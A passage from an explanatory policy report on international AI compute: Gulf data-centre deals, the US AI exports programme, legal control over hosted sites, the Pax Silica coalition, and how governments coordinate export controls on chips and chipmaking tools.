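| Chips approved in November 2025 | up to 35,000, possibly shared with Humain | up to 35,000, possibly shared with G42 |
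| First delivery | by May 2026 | late 2025 |
| Country's investment pledge to the United States | $1.4 trillion | $1 trillion |

Humain plans to install up to 600,000 Nvidia units within three years, some of them in the United States, and Amazon is to run up to 150,000 in Riyadh, according to أموال's *هُومَان تتسلم أول شحنة من أحدث رقاقات الذكاء الاصطناعي من NVIDIA*. The approved 35,000 are about 6% of Humain's planned maximum.

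Humain has also secured little money relative to its plans. In November 2026 a state infrastructure fund agreed to provide up to $667 million, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. The Aramco transaction brought contributions of about $2.6 billion for future investment, and Humain hopes to raise another $2.5 billion through a data-centre fund that regulators have yet to approve. At $30 billion per gigawatt, the 2027 target would cost about $51 billion, almost nine times the three sums combined. Tenants and partners could cover part of the difference by bringing their own equipment.

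Humain therefore needs customers whose contracts will persuade lenders. Nebius, a European cloud company, has signed a preliminary framework agreement for up to 50 megawatts from late 2027. The California start-up Luma AI has agreed to move computing work to Saudi Arabia, but Humain had led a $900 million investment round in Luma, so the deal is weak evidence of what independent customers want.

### Complete AI systems for export

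Other countries can buy American AI systems without an agreement on the scale of Abu Dhabi's. In November 2026 the Commerce Department selected the first 33 groups of companies for its American SI Exports Program. (US government documents of late 2026 use "super intelligence", or SI, to mean artificial intelligence, not AI beyond human ability.) The department chose the groups from 78 applications, and 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead them, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*.

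Each group offers a package with five layers: hardware, data tools, models, security and applications. Non-Chinese foreign companies can take part, but each group's leader must be American. American owners must hold at least 51% of the company responsible for the model, and hardware automatically meets the American-content requirement if at least 51% of its value is American, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026). Since Taiwan makes most of Nvidia's processors, the hardware in some packages may fall short of that share, and those groups would have to satisfy the Commerce Department in another way.

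American diplomats present the packages to foreign buyers as a menu. The sellers get faster export licence reviews and priority referrals for federal loans (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). The Export-Import Bank, which lends to foreign buyers of American goods, started a programme for AI exports in May 2026 (Pillsbury, 2026). A second route opened on 30 November for single deals that need only some of the layers.

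The 33 selected packages have added no computing power by themselves, because selection does not mean that anything has been sold. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned that the programme could end up approving deals that companies would have pursued without it. The selection criteria partly address this, because they favour markets where American support could change a buyer's choice between American and Chinese technology, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*. That would direct help to contested markets, which are not necessarily the countries with the least computing power.

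### Who can give orders at such a site

A data centre built this way has at least five layers of control. The table shows who holds each one at Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate.

| Layer | Who holds it | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chip licence | US Department of Commerce | Set conditions on exports and stop later deliveries |
| Ownership | G42 and its partners | Decide on expansion, sale and tenants |
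| Operation | OpenAI and Oracle | Admit users, run the software and hold the encryption keys |
| Host-country law | UAE | Order disclosure, enter the building and cut the power |
| Operator's home-country law | United States | Order the operator to disclose data, or forbid it to |

Suppose an Emirati authority orders the American operator to hand over a customer's messages and a copy of the AI model that processed them, and the US government forbids both.

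The American position on the messages is fairly strong, because US law generally bars American providers from giving the content of communications to a foreign government that has no agreement with the United States under the CLOUD Act of 2018. Britain and Australia have agreements, but the UAE does not, so it would normally have to send its request through the American authorities. The operator would break Emirati law by refusing the UAE's order and American law by complying.

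The legal basis for withholding the model is weaker. In January 2025 the United States imposed export controls on the weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) of certain closed models, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The November 2026 chip rule withdrew that regulation, according to IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*. Unless the Commerce Department still controls weights under another rule, it would have to rely mainly on conditions in the chip licence.

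If the operator keeps its encryption keys in the United States, police who seize the servers can't read the files on them. A model in use is more exposed, since the chips must process it in readable form. Manufacturers have added protections against copying, but researchers with physical access to the machine have defeated similar protections.

The Commerce Department could respond by revoking the licence. This would stop new deliveries, and the operator would probably have to end its support, but it wouldn't switch off the chips already in Abu Dhabi. The threat is strongest now, when G42 has received only a first batch. It will weaken as the buildings fill up, then strengthen again when the installed chips become outdated.

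If G42 ran the computers itself, the United States would have no American operator to command and would have to rely on the licence. The reported four-fifths share for American companies therefore gives Washington more control as well as giving those companies more capacity.

The same laws can also work against the host. Under the CLOUD Act, an American court can order an American provider to hand over data it controls in Abu Dhabi. The provider can object that complying would break foreign law, but this entitles it to have the order cancelled only in limited circumstances.

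### Data embassies and sovereign clouds

In a data embassy, one state keeps its data in another state's territory, largely outside the host's law. A treaty protects the premises much as diplomatic law protects an embassy. Estonia made the first such agreement with Luxembourg in 2017 to keep copies of essential government records abroad. Luxembourg's authorities may not enter the server room without Estonia's permission. The two countries needed a treaty because it was doubtful that ordinary diplomatic law covered a room of servers.

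Saudi Arabia published a draft law in April 2025 that would extend the idea to commercial computing. A foreign government could have a data centre governed by its own law, and cloud providers could also store customers' data under the law of a chosen foreign state. In the example above, an order from the host would then breach an agreement with that state. But the agreement would not bind the United States, which could still refuse chips or send orders to an American operator. A host willing to breach the agreement could also still cut off the electricity.

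Sovereign clouds are meant to limit the reach of the operator's home-country law. In one arrangement, an American provider sets up a separate European subsidiary with local staff, as Amazon has. American courts can still give orders to the parent company, and in June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate that he could not guarantee that French data would never reach US authorities without France's consent. In another arrangement, a local company runs American software on its own premises, as the French venture Bleu does with Microsoft's. This gives better protection against American legal orders, but the software still needs updates from the United States.

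Neither arrangement changes the chip licence. Aleria sells Emirati ministries and banks "sovereign" computing that runs entirely on Nvidia processors. Its customers gain control over where their data are and who handles them, but Aleria still needs American permission to expand.

### Computing time for countries that have little

Few countries have the capital that the Gulf states bring to these agreements. The realistic options for the rest are a share of existing machines or subsidies that let their researchers rent computing time.

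The United Nations has proposed a global fund for AI, and Secretary-General António Guterres set a target of $3 billion for it in February 2026. Contributions would be voluntary, and the money would have to cover training and data as well as computing. If all of it went on computing, it would pay for a one-gigawatt data centre for about four months, based on Epoch AI's estimate of running and replacement costs. African governments announced a larger goal in Kigali in April 2025, a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, but their declaration was political and obliges nobody to pay.

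Companies have so far made more concrete plans in Africa than governments have. Cassava Technologies planned to install 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa and to reach 12,000 across five African countries within about four years. In November 2025 the UAE promised $1 billion for AI in Africa, which could make it a supplier of computing power to countries that have no agreement with the United States. The American licence conditions would still apply to any chips it used for this.

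Switzerland launched the International Computation and AI Network with Finnish, African and other partners in 2024. The network gives researchers who work on development problems access to existing European supercomputers, including LUMI. It needs no new data centre, so it is cheap and quick to start. But such supercomputers run jobs from a queue, so they suit a research project better than a health service that needs answers at any hour.

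India has committed more money to its scheme, though it serves only one country. In 2024 the government approved about $1.25 billion over five years for the IndiaAI Mission, part of it for computing. Private companies own the chips, and the state pays up to 40% of the price for approved users. By late 2025 the companies had made about 38,000 chips available, at an average price of less than a dollar an hour. A group of small states could copy this method by pooling their subsidies and buying from several providers. They wouldn't have to agree on which state should host a data centre, often the hardest question in a joint project.

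### Access and dependence

The case for hosting is that it brings advanced computing to places that would otherwise have much less. Saudi ministries and companies already use Humain's cloud, and Aleria runs national systems in the UAE. Emirati institutions have trained models, such as the Arabic-language Jais, that people elsewhere can use. Hosting may also add to the world's supply of computing power, because Gulf governments plan power stations and data centres together, while American developers can wait years for a grid connection.

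Much of the new capacity is likely to serve foreign customers. In Humain's latest Nvidia plan, 50 of the 84 megawatts are for one unnamed American customer, and Nebius may take half of the first 100 megawatts at another Saudi site. These tenants help to pay for buildings and power lines that local users can share, so hosting can give local users more access to computing power even when most of the chips serve foreigners. How much more depends on whether the host reserves capacity for its own users, and at what price.

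The UAE and Saudi Arabia both depend on US export licences for their chips. The UAE waited about a year between the agreement and the first announced delivery, and it will need new licences for each new generation of chips. It has also given up its main alternative by cutting AI ties with China. The UAE's ambassador said in May 2026 that his country was "not hedging". Saudi Arabia buys from Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, which protects it if one company runs short but not if the US government refuses a licence, since all three are American.

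American companies also depend on the Gulf for money and electricity, though less than the Gulf depends on them, and the damage to Amazon's data centres was still disrupting its services in the region six months later. But those companies can move work to other countries, while the UAE has no other supplier of equal chips. A country that buys a package from the American menu and invests nothing in return has even less bargaining power. It can still negotiate for the right to keep using installed equipment and models after a dispute, and for data formats that would let it change provider.

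## Pax Silica, the US-led coalition on AI supply chains

Pax Silica is a coalition of governments that want to depend less on China for AI chips and the minerals, energy and equipment needed for them. The US State Department launched it in December 2025, and Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, leads it. The name is Latin for "silicon peace". Members sign political declarations that aren't legally binding and agree on projects with the United States separately, so what a country gains or gives up depends more on the projects than on the declarations.

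Governments have signed three main texts under the initiative so far, and the list of signatories differs each time.

| Text | Date | Signatories | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | 12 December 2025 | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 | Supply chains for AI |
| Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership | 25 June 2026 | 35 | Policies that favour AI development |
| San Francisco Declaration | 15 November 2026 | 10 | Protection of technology and infrastructure |

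### What the founders agreed in December 2025

The signatories of the founding declaration recognised that their economic security depends on suppliers they can trust. They agreed to cooperate on software, data infrastructure, chips and mineral refining, and to protect private investment from overproduction and dumping (selling abroad at unfairly low prices), according to KBS World's *Pax Silica*. They also want to reduce "coercive dependencies", which the State Department described as reliance on suppliers that could use it to pressure other countries. The department said the initiative was not meant to isolate any one country, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Still, reliance on Chinese gallium and rare earths fits the department's description of a coercive dependency better than most.

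The declaration isn't binding, as Semafor's *US to announce Norway’s inclusion in Pax Silica group* points out. A signatory doesn't have to finance a refinery, buy from a partner or turn away a Chinese supplier. According to The Indian Express' *India set to join US-led Pax Silica today*, the State Department expects members to keep "countries of concern" from gaining undue control over sensitive technologies and infrastructure. Each government decides how to do that under its own laws.

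Some governments expect benefits that the declaration doesn't guarantee. According to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026), Saeed Al Hajeri, an Emirati minister of state, said his country's investments would now pass faster through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. The committee reviews foreign takeovers for security risks. The Dutch government expects more financing for AI and more high-tech jobs.

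Membership also has a practical use in the EU, where it can help a country's companies qualify for the AI gigafactory consortia.

### Who has signed

The best-supported total is 25 signatories in August 2026: 24 countries and the EU.

| Date of signing | Signatories | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | 7 |
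| January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates | 9 |
| February 2026 | India | 10 |
| March to May 2026 | Sweden, Finland, Philippines, Norway | 14 |
| 23–26 June 2026 | EU, Germany, Greece, Netherlands, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan, Panama and one other | 24 |
| 31 July 2026 | Italy | 25 |

Published membership totals range from 22 to 27. Helberg gave the lowest, 22, on 25 June, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). The June figure in the table comes from the list the State Department published on 26 June, which included ten new signatories from that week, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The think tank ITIF also counts 25 for August in *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts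 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, but Taiwan takes part without having signed.

Lists with 27 names include El Salvador, Paraguay and Portugal. News reports named nine of the State Department's ten countries, and none of these three was among them, so at most one can be the tenth. The others probably signed only the AI Opportunity statement, which governments signed at the same summit.

The Netherlands signed on 24 June 2026, when its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, visited Washington, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI* (2026). Some reports say it signed in December 2025, including Business Standard's *India in talks with US to join Pax Silica* (2025), which also lists the UAE among that month's signatories. KBS World reported that both countries attended the first summit but didn't sign.

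The European Commission signed on behalf of the EU, as it announced in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), but its signature did not make each member state a signatory. Germany, Greece, Italy, Finland, Sweden and the Netherlands signed in their own names, while France had not done so by August.

Membership is not exclusive either. Singapore and Kazakhstan also belong to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China promotes.

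### The AI Opportunity statement

At the coalition's second summit, in Washington in June 2026, 35 "countries and regions" signed the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, according to *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). At least ten of them had not signed the Pax Silica Declaration.

The statement deals more with how governments should treat AI than with where chips come from. The signatories recognised the importance of minerals, energy, computing power and chip factories. They promised to use the opportunities of AI, favour regulation that helps innovation, cooperate more broadly and mobilise private companies, according to ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026). MLex summarised the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict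 regulation.

Helberg likewise argued in his speech that the future of AI would depend on who builds first and builds the most capacity. It "will not be determined by who regulates first," he said, according to Business Standard's *India, 34 others sign statement on AI opportunity at Pax Silica Summit* (2026).

That report also described the 35 countries as having signed on to the American supply-chain initiative, which confuses the June statement's signatories with Pax Silica's members. A government that signed only the June statement endorsed an approach to regulation but did not join Pax Silica. It can also keep its existing AI laws, because a joint statement can't repeal them.

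### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, the seven founding governments of Pax Silica, along with Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India, signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. According to the full text in Tulsa Today, they agreed on two categories of things the coalition should protect.

Sensitive technologies include the goods, software, materials, knowledge and means of production that AI supply chains need. A technology counts as sensitive if "hostile actors" could use it to gain a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage over the signatories. It also counts if its unauthorised transfer or misuse could seriously threaten their security.

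Critical infrastructure covers the physical and digital systems that support those supply chains. The examples in the text are ports and terminals; transport, communications and logistics networks; the energy and computing systems they run on; and the digital platforms that coordinate them. A system qualifies if its disruption, its control by a hostile party or a leak of its data would cause significant harm.

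The declaration's definitions would be hard to apply at a border because they describe goods by what might happen if a hostile actor obtained them. An export-control list instead uses technical features that a customs officer can check. The ten governments didn't say who counts as hostile or how large an advantage must be to be meaningful. They would probably agree that the definitions cover an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, but could easily disagree about an older chipmaking tool or a port terminal run by a Chinese company.

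The signatories resolved only to set up working groups. In the rest of the declaration they state points of agreement, including that protecting these technologies is "a shared endeavor". They stress cooperation in enforcing their "respective policies", so each country keeps its own rules. If one signatory sold a port to a buyer the others distrusted, they could complain in a working group but would have no right under the declaration to stop the sale.

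The State Department proposed five groups in its introduction to the declaration:

- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- the use of AI in important sectors
- cooperation on supply chains
- safe harbours and supply-chain security hubs
- AI security and resilience

The introduction doesn't name the groups' chairs or give their budgets or deadlines, so it doesn't show which of the groups India might lead. At the San Francisco meeting, officials discussed what the groups could deliver over the following six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). On that schedule, any first results would come around May 2027.

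Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were not among the ten. That doesn't necessarily mean they refused, because the ten were the first governments to sign the original declaration, and the State Department called the meeting a founders' retreat. But their absence matters for chips, because the Netherlands, home of ASML, and Germany, home of ASML's mirror supplier, took no part in defining sensitive technology.

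Supporters see the declaration as a step from general aims to practical work. Erez Askal, head of Israel's National AI Directorate, called the idea behind it "Collaborative Sovereignty", meaning that countries can better keep control of their technology in alliances than alone, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*. Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* proposed judging the declaration by whether partners' access to chips, critical minerals and energy infrastructure changes.

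That day, the US Commerce Department also published its rule on access to American AI chips through data centres in third countries (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). Companies had more reason to read this document, because the rule is law and they can face penalties for breaking it.

### What has happened to the money

Before the US government pays out public money, a department normally announces what it intends to spend, Congress then appropriates the money, and the department commits it in a signed award. As of mid-November 2026, it was not clear that Pax Silica's two main sums had moved beyond the announcement, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026).

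| | Pax Silica Fund | Cargo verification, starting in Panama |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | $250 million, March 2026 | up to $50 million, June 2026 |
| Appropriated by Congress for this purpose | no amount confirmed | no amount confirmed |
| Awarded or paid by 17 November 2026 | no amount confirmed | no award confirmed |

The fund is for critical minerals, factories and infrastructure for the chip supply chain. The State Department said in March that it intended to work with Congress to allocate the $250 million from foreign assistance. In the autumn, the Senate Appropriations Committee used its explanatory statement for the 2027 budget to call for a State Department strategy covering Pax Silica. This shows some interest in Congress, but the statement is not law and provides no money.

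Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spend $250 million in about three hours. That would pay for at most 1% of a 2-nanometre fab module, though it could cover a larger share of a mineral refining plant, which usually costs much less.

Helberg has described the fund as a way to "leverage public dollars", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A New Wave of Foreign Assistance*. The fund is meant to attract larger sums from investors, and Bean lists SoftBank of Japan, Singapore's state investor Temasek and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala as proposed participants. If investors contributed ten dollars for every public dollar, the fund would have $2.75 billion, about a tenth of the cost of one such module. It is therefore more likely to affect mines, refineries and packaging plants than the supply of advanced chips.

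Helberg also announced projects without published budgets at the June summit. He said the United States and Kazakhstan would set up an economic security zone to protect mineral supplies, and that Stanford University would develop a curriculum for engineers and manufacturing managers in member countries, according to Jewish Insider.

### Checking cargo in Panama

The cargo project is the most developed of the coalition's plans. The State Department wants a digital platform, which it has called PaxPass, to check shipments of AI-related goods and speed trusted ones through customs. It has called the wider network of routes the "Silicon Highway". The project starts with Panama because so much trade passes through its canal.

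A company sending servers or minerals through Panama would submit its cargo manifest and customs declaration. The platform would protect these records cryptographically, for example with a digital signature, a code that stops matching if someone alters the record. AI software would then compare the documents with shipping records and other commercial data to estimate the risk that something was wrong. Low-risk cargo would go through faster, and customs officers could concentrate on the rest. The decision to hold or release a container would remain subject to Panamanian law. The State Department has left the technical standard to applicants, so the finished system may differ.

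A digital signature proves that nobody has changed a record since it was signed, but not that the record was true. A smuggler who declares AI servers as ordinary computers still gets a valid signature. To catch him, the software would have to detect a mismatch, such as an implausible weight or buyer, or an officer would have to open the container.

Bean suggests that tracking goods in real time could help enforce export controls on both minerals and AI chips. It would probably help more with minerals, because AI processors are light and expensive enough to ship by air, so smugglers could avoid Panama. Expanding the tracking to other countries would close some of these gaps if their systems could exchange data.

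The platform would also be a new target because it would hold confidential information about who ships what to whom. That information would make it critical infrastructure under the San Francisco Declaration. Bureaucracy Times raises further questions about who could see the data, how a company could correct an error and what would happen to firms that don't obtain trusted status. A small exporter wrongly marked as high-risk could lose customers to competitors whose cargo clears sooner.

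The funding rules give the United States most of the control. Only American companies, non-profit organisations and universities may apply, according to the US State Department's *Questions and Answers* (2026) for applicants. The department will be closely involved in carrying out the project and must approve foreign participants. It will choose the countries for the second phase once the first has succeeded. These could include India, several Latin American countries, and Indonesia, which has not signed the Pax Silica Declaration.

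The $50 million has to pay for both phases. The department may make up to three awards, each capped at $50 million in the listing, but the total available is also $50 million. The listing also shows estimated programme funding of $0, which may be an administrative error. Bean writes of a request for $50 billion, almost certainly a mistake for the $50 million in the department's answers.

Applications closed on 20 August 2026. No award had been confirmed three months later, but departments often take longer than that to choose a recipient and publish the result, so the delay doesn't prove that the project has stalled.

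### The planned hub in the Philippines

In April 2026 the United States and the Philippines announced a 4,000-acre (about 16 square kilometres) industrial hub, mainly in New Clark City, north of Manila. It is the largest site planned under Pax Silica. (Semafor gives the size as 4,000 square feet, which is too small for an industrial hub, and Bean gives it as 40,000 acres.) The Philippine trade department says the hub will focus on advanced manufacturing, not AI data centres. Bean expects it to suit chip packaging and mineral refining, which could benefit from the country's nickel and copper and its lower labour costs.

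The Philippines has provided the land to the State Department for two years, according to Semafor. That is enough time to plan the site and look for investors, but a fab such as TSMC's in Dresden takes longer to build. A company would want secure rights to the land for much longer before building a plant there. Helberg planned to bring logistics, technology and manufacturing executives to the site, but Bean wrote after the June summit that partnerships with companies still had to be finalised.

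In May, a dispute broke out over which country's law would apply there. Joshua Bingcang, who heads the Philippine agency responsible for the land, said the United States had asked for the zone to operate under American law and for its personnel to have diplomatic immunity, and that his government had refused. Helberg denied having sought immunity and said the aim was to give investors legal certainty. A State Department spokesperson declined to explain the difference between the two accounts. The Philippine government maintains that its own law will apply.

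Opposition began as soon as the plan became public. Kilusang Magbubukid ng Pilipinas, a farmers' organisation, called the zone a "massive sellout" and warned that it would displace farming communities and reduce food production. A coalition of scientists and technologists feared that the Philippines would supply raw materials while the profitable manufacturing stayed abroad. Environmental groups objected to the water and electricity that chip plants use, and other critics warned that the hub could become a target in a war between the United States and China.

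The government responds that the hub will bring foreign capital and help Philippine firms move into more valuable work. Ceferino Rodolfo, a trade undersecretary, said the companies would have to offset the social costs of their projects without extra public subsidies. How well that would protect residents depends on the terms of contracts, most of which don't exist yet.

The signing took place in San Francisco in November. That month, large protests broke out in the Philippines, where President Trump was due at a summit of South-East Asian leaders. Police used force against the protesters, and Kapatid, a group that supports political prisoners, counted 306 arrests in a single day. The protesters opposed Trump's visit as well as the hub, so the size of the protests does not directly measure local opposition to Pax Silica.

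### Criticisms and replies

Critics call Pax Silica non-binding, unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent in its membership, according to Bean, who nonetheless supports it.

Pax Silica has since added two of the four partners it was first criticised for leaving out. When the coalition began, ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* criticised the absence of Canada, Taiwan, the EU and India. Helberg replied that the United States had deliberately started with a small group central to chipmaking and would add others. India signed two months later and the EU in June. Canada, Mexico and Taiwan had still not signed by August. Taiwan is the most serious omission because it is home to TSMC, although Taiwanese officials attend meetings.

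Critics in Europe see the coalition as a way to advance American interests. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, written before the EU joined, argued that American strategy treats a fragmented Europe as easier to manage, and that Europe's lack of a coherent chip policy weakens its bargaining position. The EU can now bargain as a bloc, but the State Department selects the coalition's projects.

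Helberg has pointed to Israel and the UAE as counterexamples, since both have built strong technology sectors with American technology. Their success shows that a small partner can benefit, but it doesn't rebut the charge that the coalition increases dependence on the United States, because both countries rely on American technology and the UAE also needs American licences for the chips.

American policy has also been inconsistent with the coalition's aims. In the week of the first summit, the US government announced that it would let Nvidia sell its advanced H200 chips to China. ORF America argued that the decision did not match the stakes described at the summit. Partners may be less willing to give up Chinese business if American companies can keep theirs.

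The coalition lacks focus partly because AI needs minerals, electricity, factories, cables and ports. Bean argues that the United States can work with each partner on whatever that partner does best, but a small staff and budget can't advance work in all these areas at once. Bean himself found few tangible results after the second summit and called for investment announcements, mineral purchase agreements or money from Congress by the coalition's first anniversary in December 2026.

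Helberg explains the lack of binding commitments by saying that the initiative was meant to be nimbler than forums such as the G7 or G20. It grew from seven signatories to 25 in under eight months, and it brought in Israel and Qatar, which are hostile to each other. A treaty with binding obligations would have taken longer and probably attracted fewer governments. But without such obligations, a partner has little assurance of help when it needs it most. If China cut off a member's gallium, for example, the others would have no duty to share their own supplies.

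## How governments coordinate export controls on chips and chipmaking tools

Export controls are law, unlike the Pax Silica declarations, and governments can fine or imprison people who break them. Each state writes its own controls and issues its own licences. Governments coordinate by persuading each other to adopt similar control lists or by applying their own rules to goods made abroad. The United States does both, which has brought it into open dispute with the Netherlands.

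### From a listed item to a penalty

An export control begins with a list of goods. The American list identifies AI chips mainly by their total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

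To send a listed chip to a restricted country, an exporter needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. BIS normally refuses licences for some combinations of chip and destination, a policy known as a presumption of denial, and reviews applications for others case by case. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for certain sales to China, provided the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 meets both limits, but the B200, from its next generation of chips, does not.

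The applicant also has to certify several things about the sale:

- It will not delay American orders or use foundry capacity that American customers need.
- Total shipments of the chip to China will not exceed half of the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The buyer will screen its own customers, so that barred organisations can't use the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory will test samples from each shipment.

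If Nvidia has shipped 1 million H200s to American customers, for example, it can send at most 500,000 to China. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications, but its officials can inspect the chips in China only with the Chinese government's cooperation.

A company that exports without a licence risks a fine of up to twice the value of the sale, and people who deliberately break the rules risk up to 20 years in prison. In 2025 the design-software company Cadence pleaded guilty and agreed to pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. BIS can also put foreign companies on its Entity List, which means suppliers need a licence to send them American goods. This can do more damage than a fine to a chipmaker that depends on American tools.

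### How American rules reach goods made abroad

Normally, a foreign-made product can go to China without an American licence if controlled American parts make up no more than 25% of its value. But the foreign direct product rule covers foreign products made with certain American technology, software or equipment, even if they contain no American parts. In 2020 the United States used the rule to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei in Taiwan, because TSMC's fabs use American tools.

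BIS applies the rule only to certain combinations of product, destination and customer. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended it to chipmaking tools in two ways. For the most sensitive tools, the rule applies when the destination is China or another country under an American arms embargo. For a wider range of tools, it applies when the deal involves a company that BIS has named for supporting China's production of advanced chips.

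In both cases, a tool qualifies if it contains a chip made with American equipment. This equipment is so common in fabs that BIS tells exporters to presume that any chip was made with it. So a machine built in Europe or Asia can come under American law because of a small control chip inside it.

BIS largely exempted exports coming from listed allied countries, which included Japan and the Netherlands but not Taiwan or South Korea. It reasoned that these allies belong to international control regimes and can control the tools themselves. Other countries can gain an exemption for the most sensitive tools by adopting equivalent controls. This gives governments a reason to copy the American rules, since doing so lets them decide on their own companies' exports.

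### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement fell behind

The Wassenaar Arrangement was meant to make such pressure unnecessary. It replaced COCOM, the Cold War committee through which Western states restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, COCOM's 17 members began negotiating a successor in 1993, and the founding states, including Russia, agreed on one in December 1995. Its 42 current members do not include China, the main target of today's chip controls, or Taiwan, home to TSMC.

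Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on common lists of weapons and of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, but each member makes its own licensing decisions. No member can block another's sale, which was possible under COCOM, the arrangement's Cold War predecessor. But every change to the lists requires consensus, so any member can keep a new control off them.

Russia has used its veto repeatedly since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that Russia blocked several additions to the list, and that a growing number of states then adopted those controls outside the arrangement. WorldECR (2024) points out that members can't easily expel Russia, because it would have to vote for its own removal. Russia has also blocked new members such as Montenegro, according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining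 international agreement on arms export control* (2025).

The Wassenaar Arrangement still functions to some extent. Its members updated the control lists again in 2025, according to the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). Russia's vetoes have added to delays, but negotiations over a new item were already slow before them. The members also never agreed to treat China as a target, so the arrangement would probably have struggled with the chip controls of 2022 even without Russia.

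Western governments have responded by adopting the blocked controls separately but in similar words, an approach that CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* calls "Wassenaar minus one". In September 2024 the United States created a licence exception for exports of certain new technologies to countries with equivalent controls. A year later, the European Commission added chipmaking and testing equipment and advanced computing circuits to the EU's common control list, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). All 27 member states now control the same items, but each still decides on its own licences.

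### The American, Japanese and Dutch controls on tools

The most important coordination was among the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, the home countries of the main toolmakers. The United States imposed controls alone in October 2022, which left Japanese and Dutch companies free to make sales that their American competitors could not. In January 2023 the three governments reached an understanding on tool exports, but they never published it.

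| Date | State | New controls |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | Blocks ASML's sale of an extreme ultraviolet machine to China |
| October 2022 | United States | Advanced AI chips, tools for advanced fabs in China, and Americans' work for such fabs |
| July 2023 | Japan | 23 types of chipmaking tool |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | ASML's newer immersion machines and some tools for depositing layers |
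| October 2023 | United States | More tools, including some older ASML immersion machines meant for advanced fabs |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | The same older immersion machines, so that ASML applies to The Hague instead of Washington |
| December 2024 | United States | High-bandwidth memory and foreign-made tools, with exemptions for allies |
| April 2025 | Netherlands | More measuring and inspection tools |

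Immersion machines project deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a layer of water to print finer patterns. They can't match extreme ultraviolet machines, but a fab can make fairly advanced chips with them by exposing each wafer several times.

The three sets of rules still differ. The American rules name China and particular Chinese companies, while the Dutch and Japanese rules cover most destinations and leave more to officials' judgement of each application. The United States also restricts what its citizens and residents may do for advanced Chinese fabs, though since late 2023 it has exempted those who work for companies based in the United States or close allies. Japan and the Netherlands have no equally broad rule for their own people.

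Servicing is the most important difference today. ASML still maintains many of its machines in China, and chipmakers rely on this work to keep production running. A ban on servicing would therefore reduce the output of machines China already has, whereas a ban on new sales limits how fast its capacity can grow.

### Approvals for one lithography machine

Suppose ASML wants to sell an NXT:2000i, one of its newer immersion machines, to an advanced Chinese fab on the Entity List. The table shows the approvals the machine could need during its life.

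| Step | Government | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Magnets with certain rare earths leave China for ASML's supplier | China | Licence |
| Zeiss sends the optics from Germany | Germany | Normally none, as they stay in the EU |
| The finished machine leaves the Netherlands | Netherlands | Licence |
| The same export under the foreign direct product rule | United States | None, thanks to the exemption for allies |
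| ASML's American engineers help to install the machine | United States | Normally none, because they work for a Dutch company |
| ASML supplies a spare part made in San Diego | United States | Licence, even if the part was in a Dutch warehouse |

The sale depends mainly on the Dutch government, which would probably refuse it. If the Dutch approved the sale, the United States could not veto it under the current exemption, but could make the machine harder to maintain by refusing licences for American parts.

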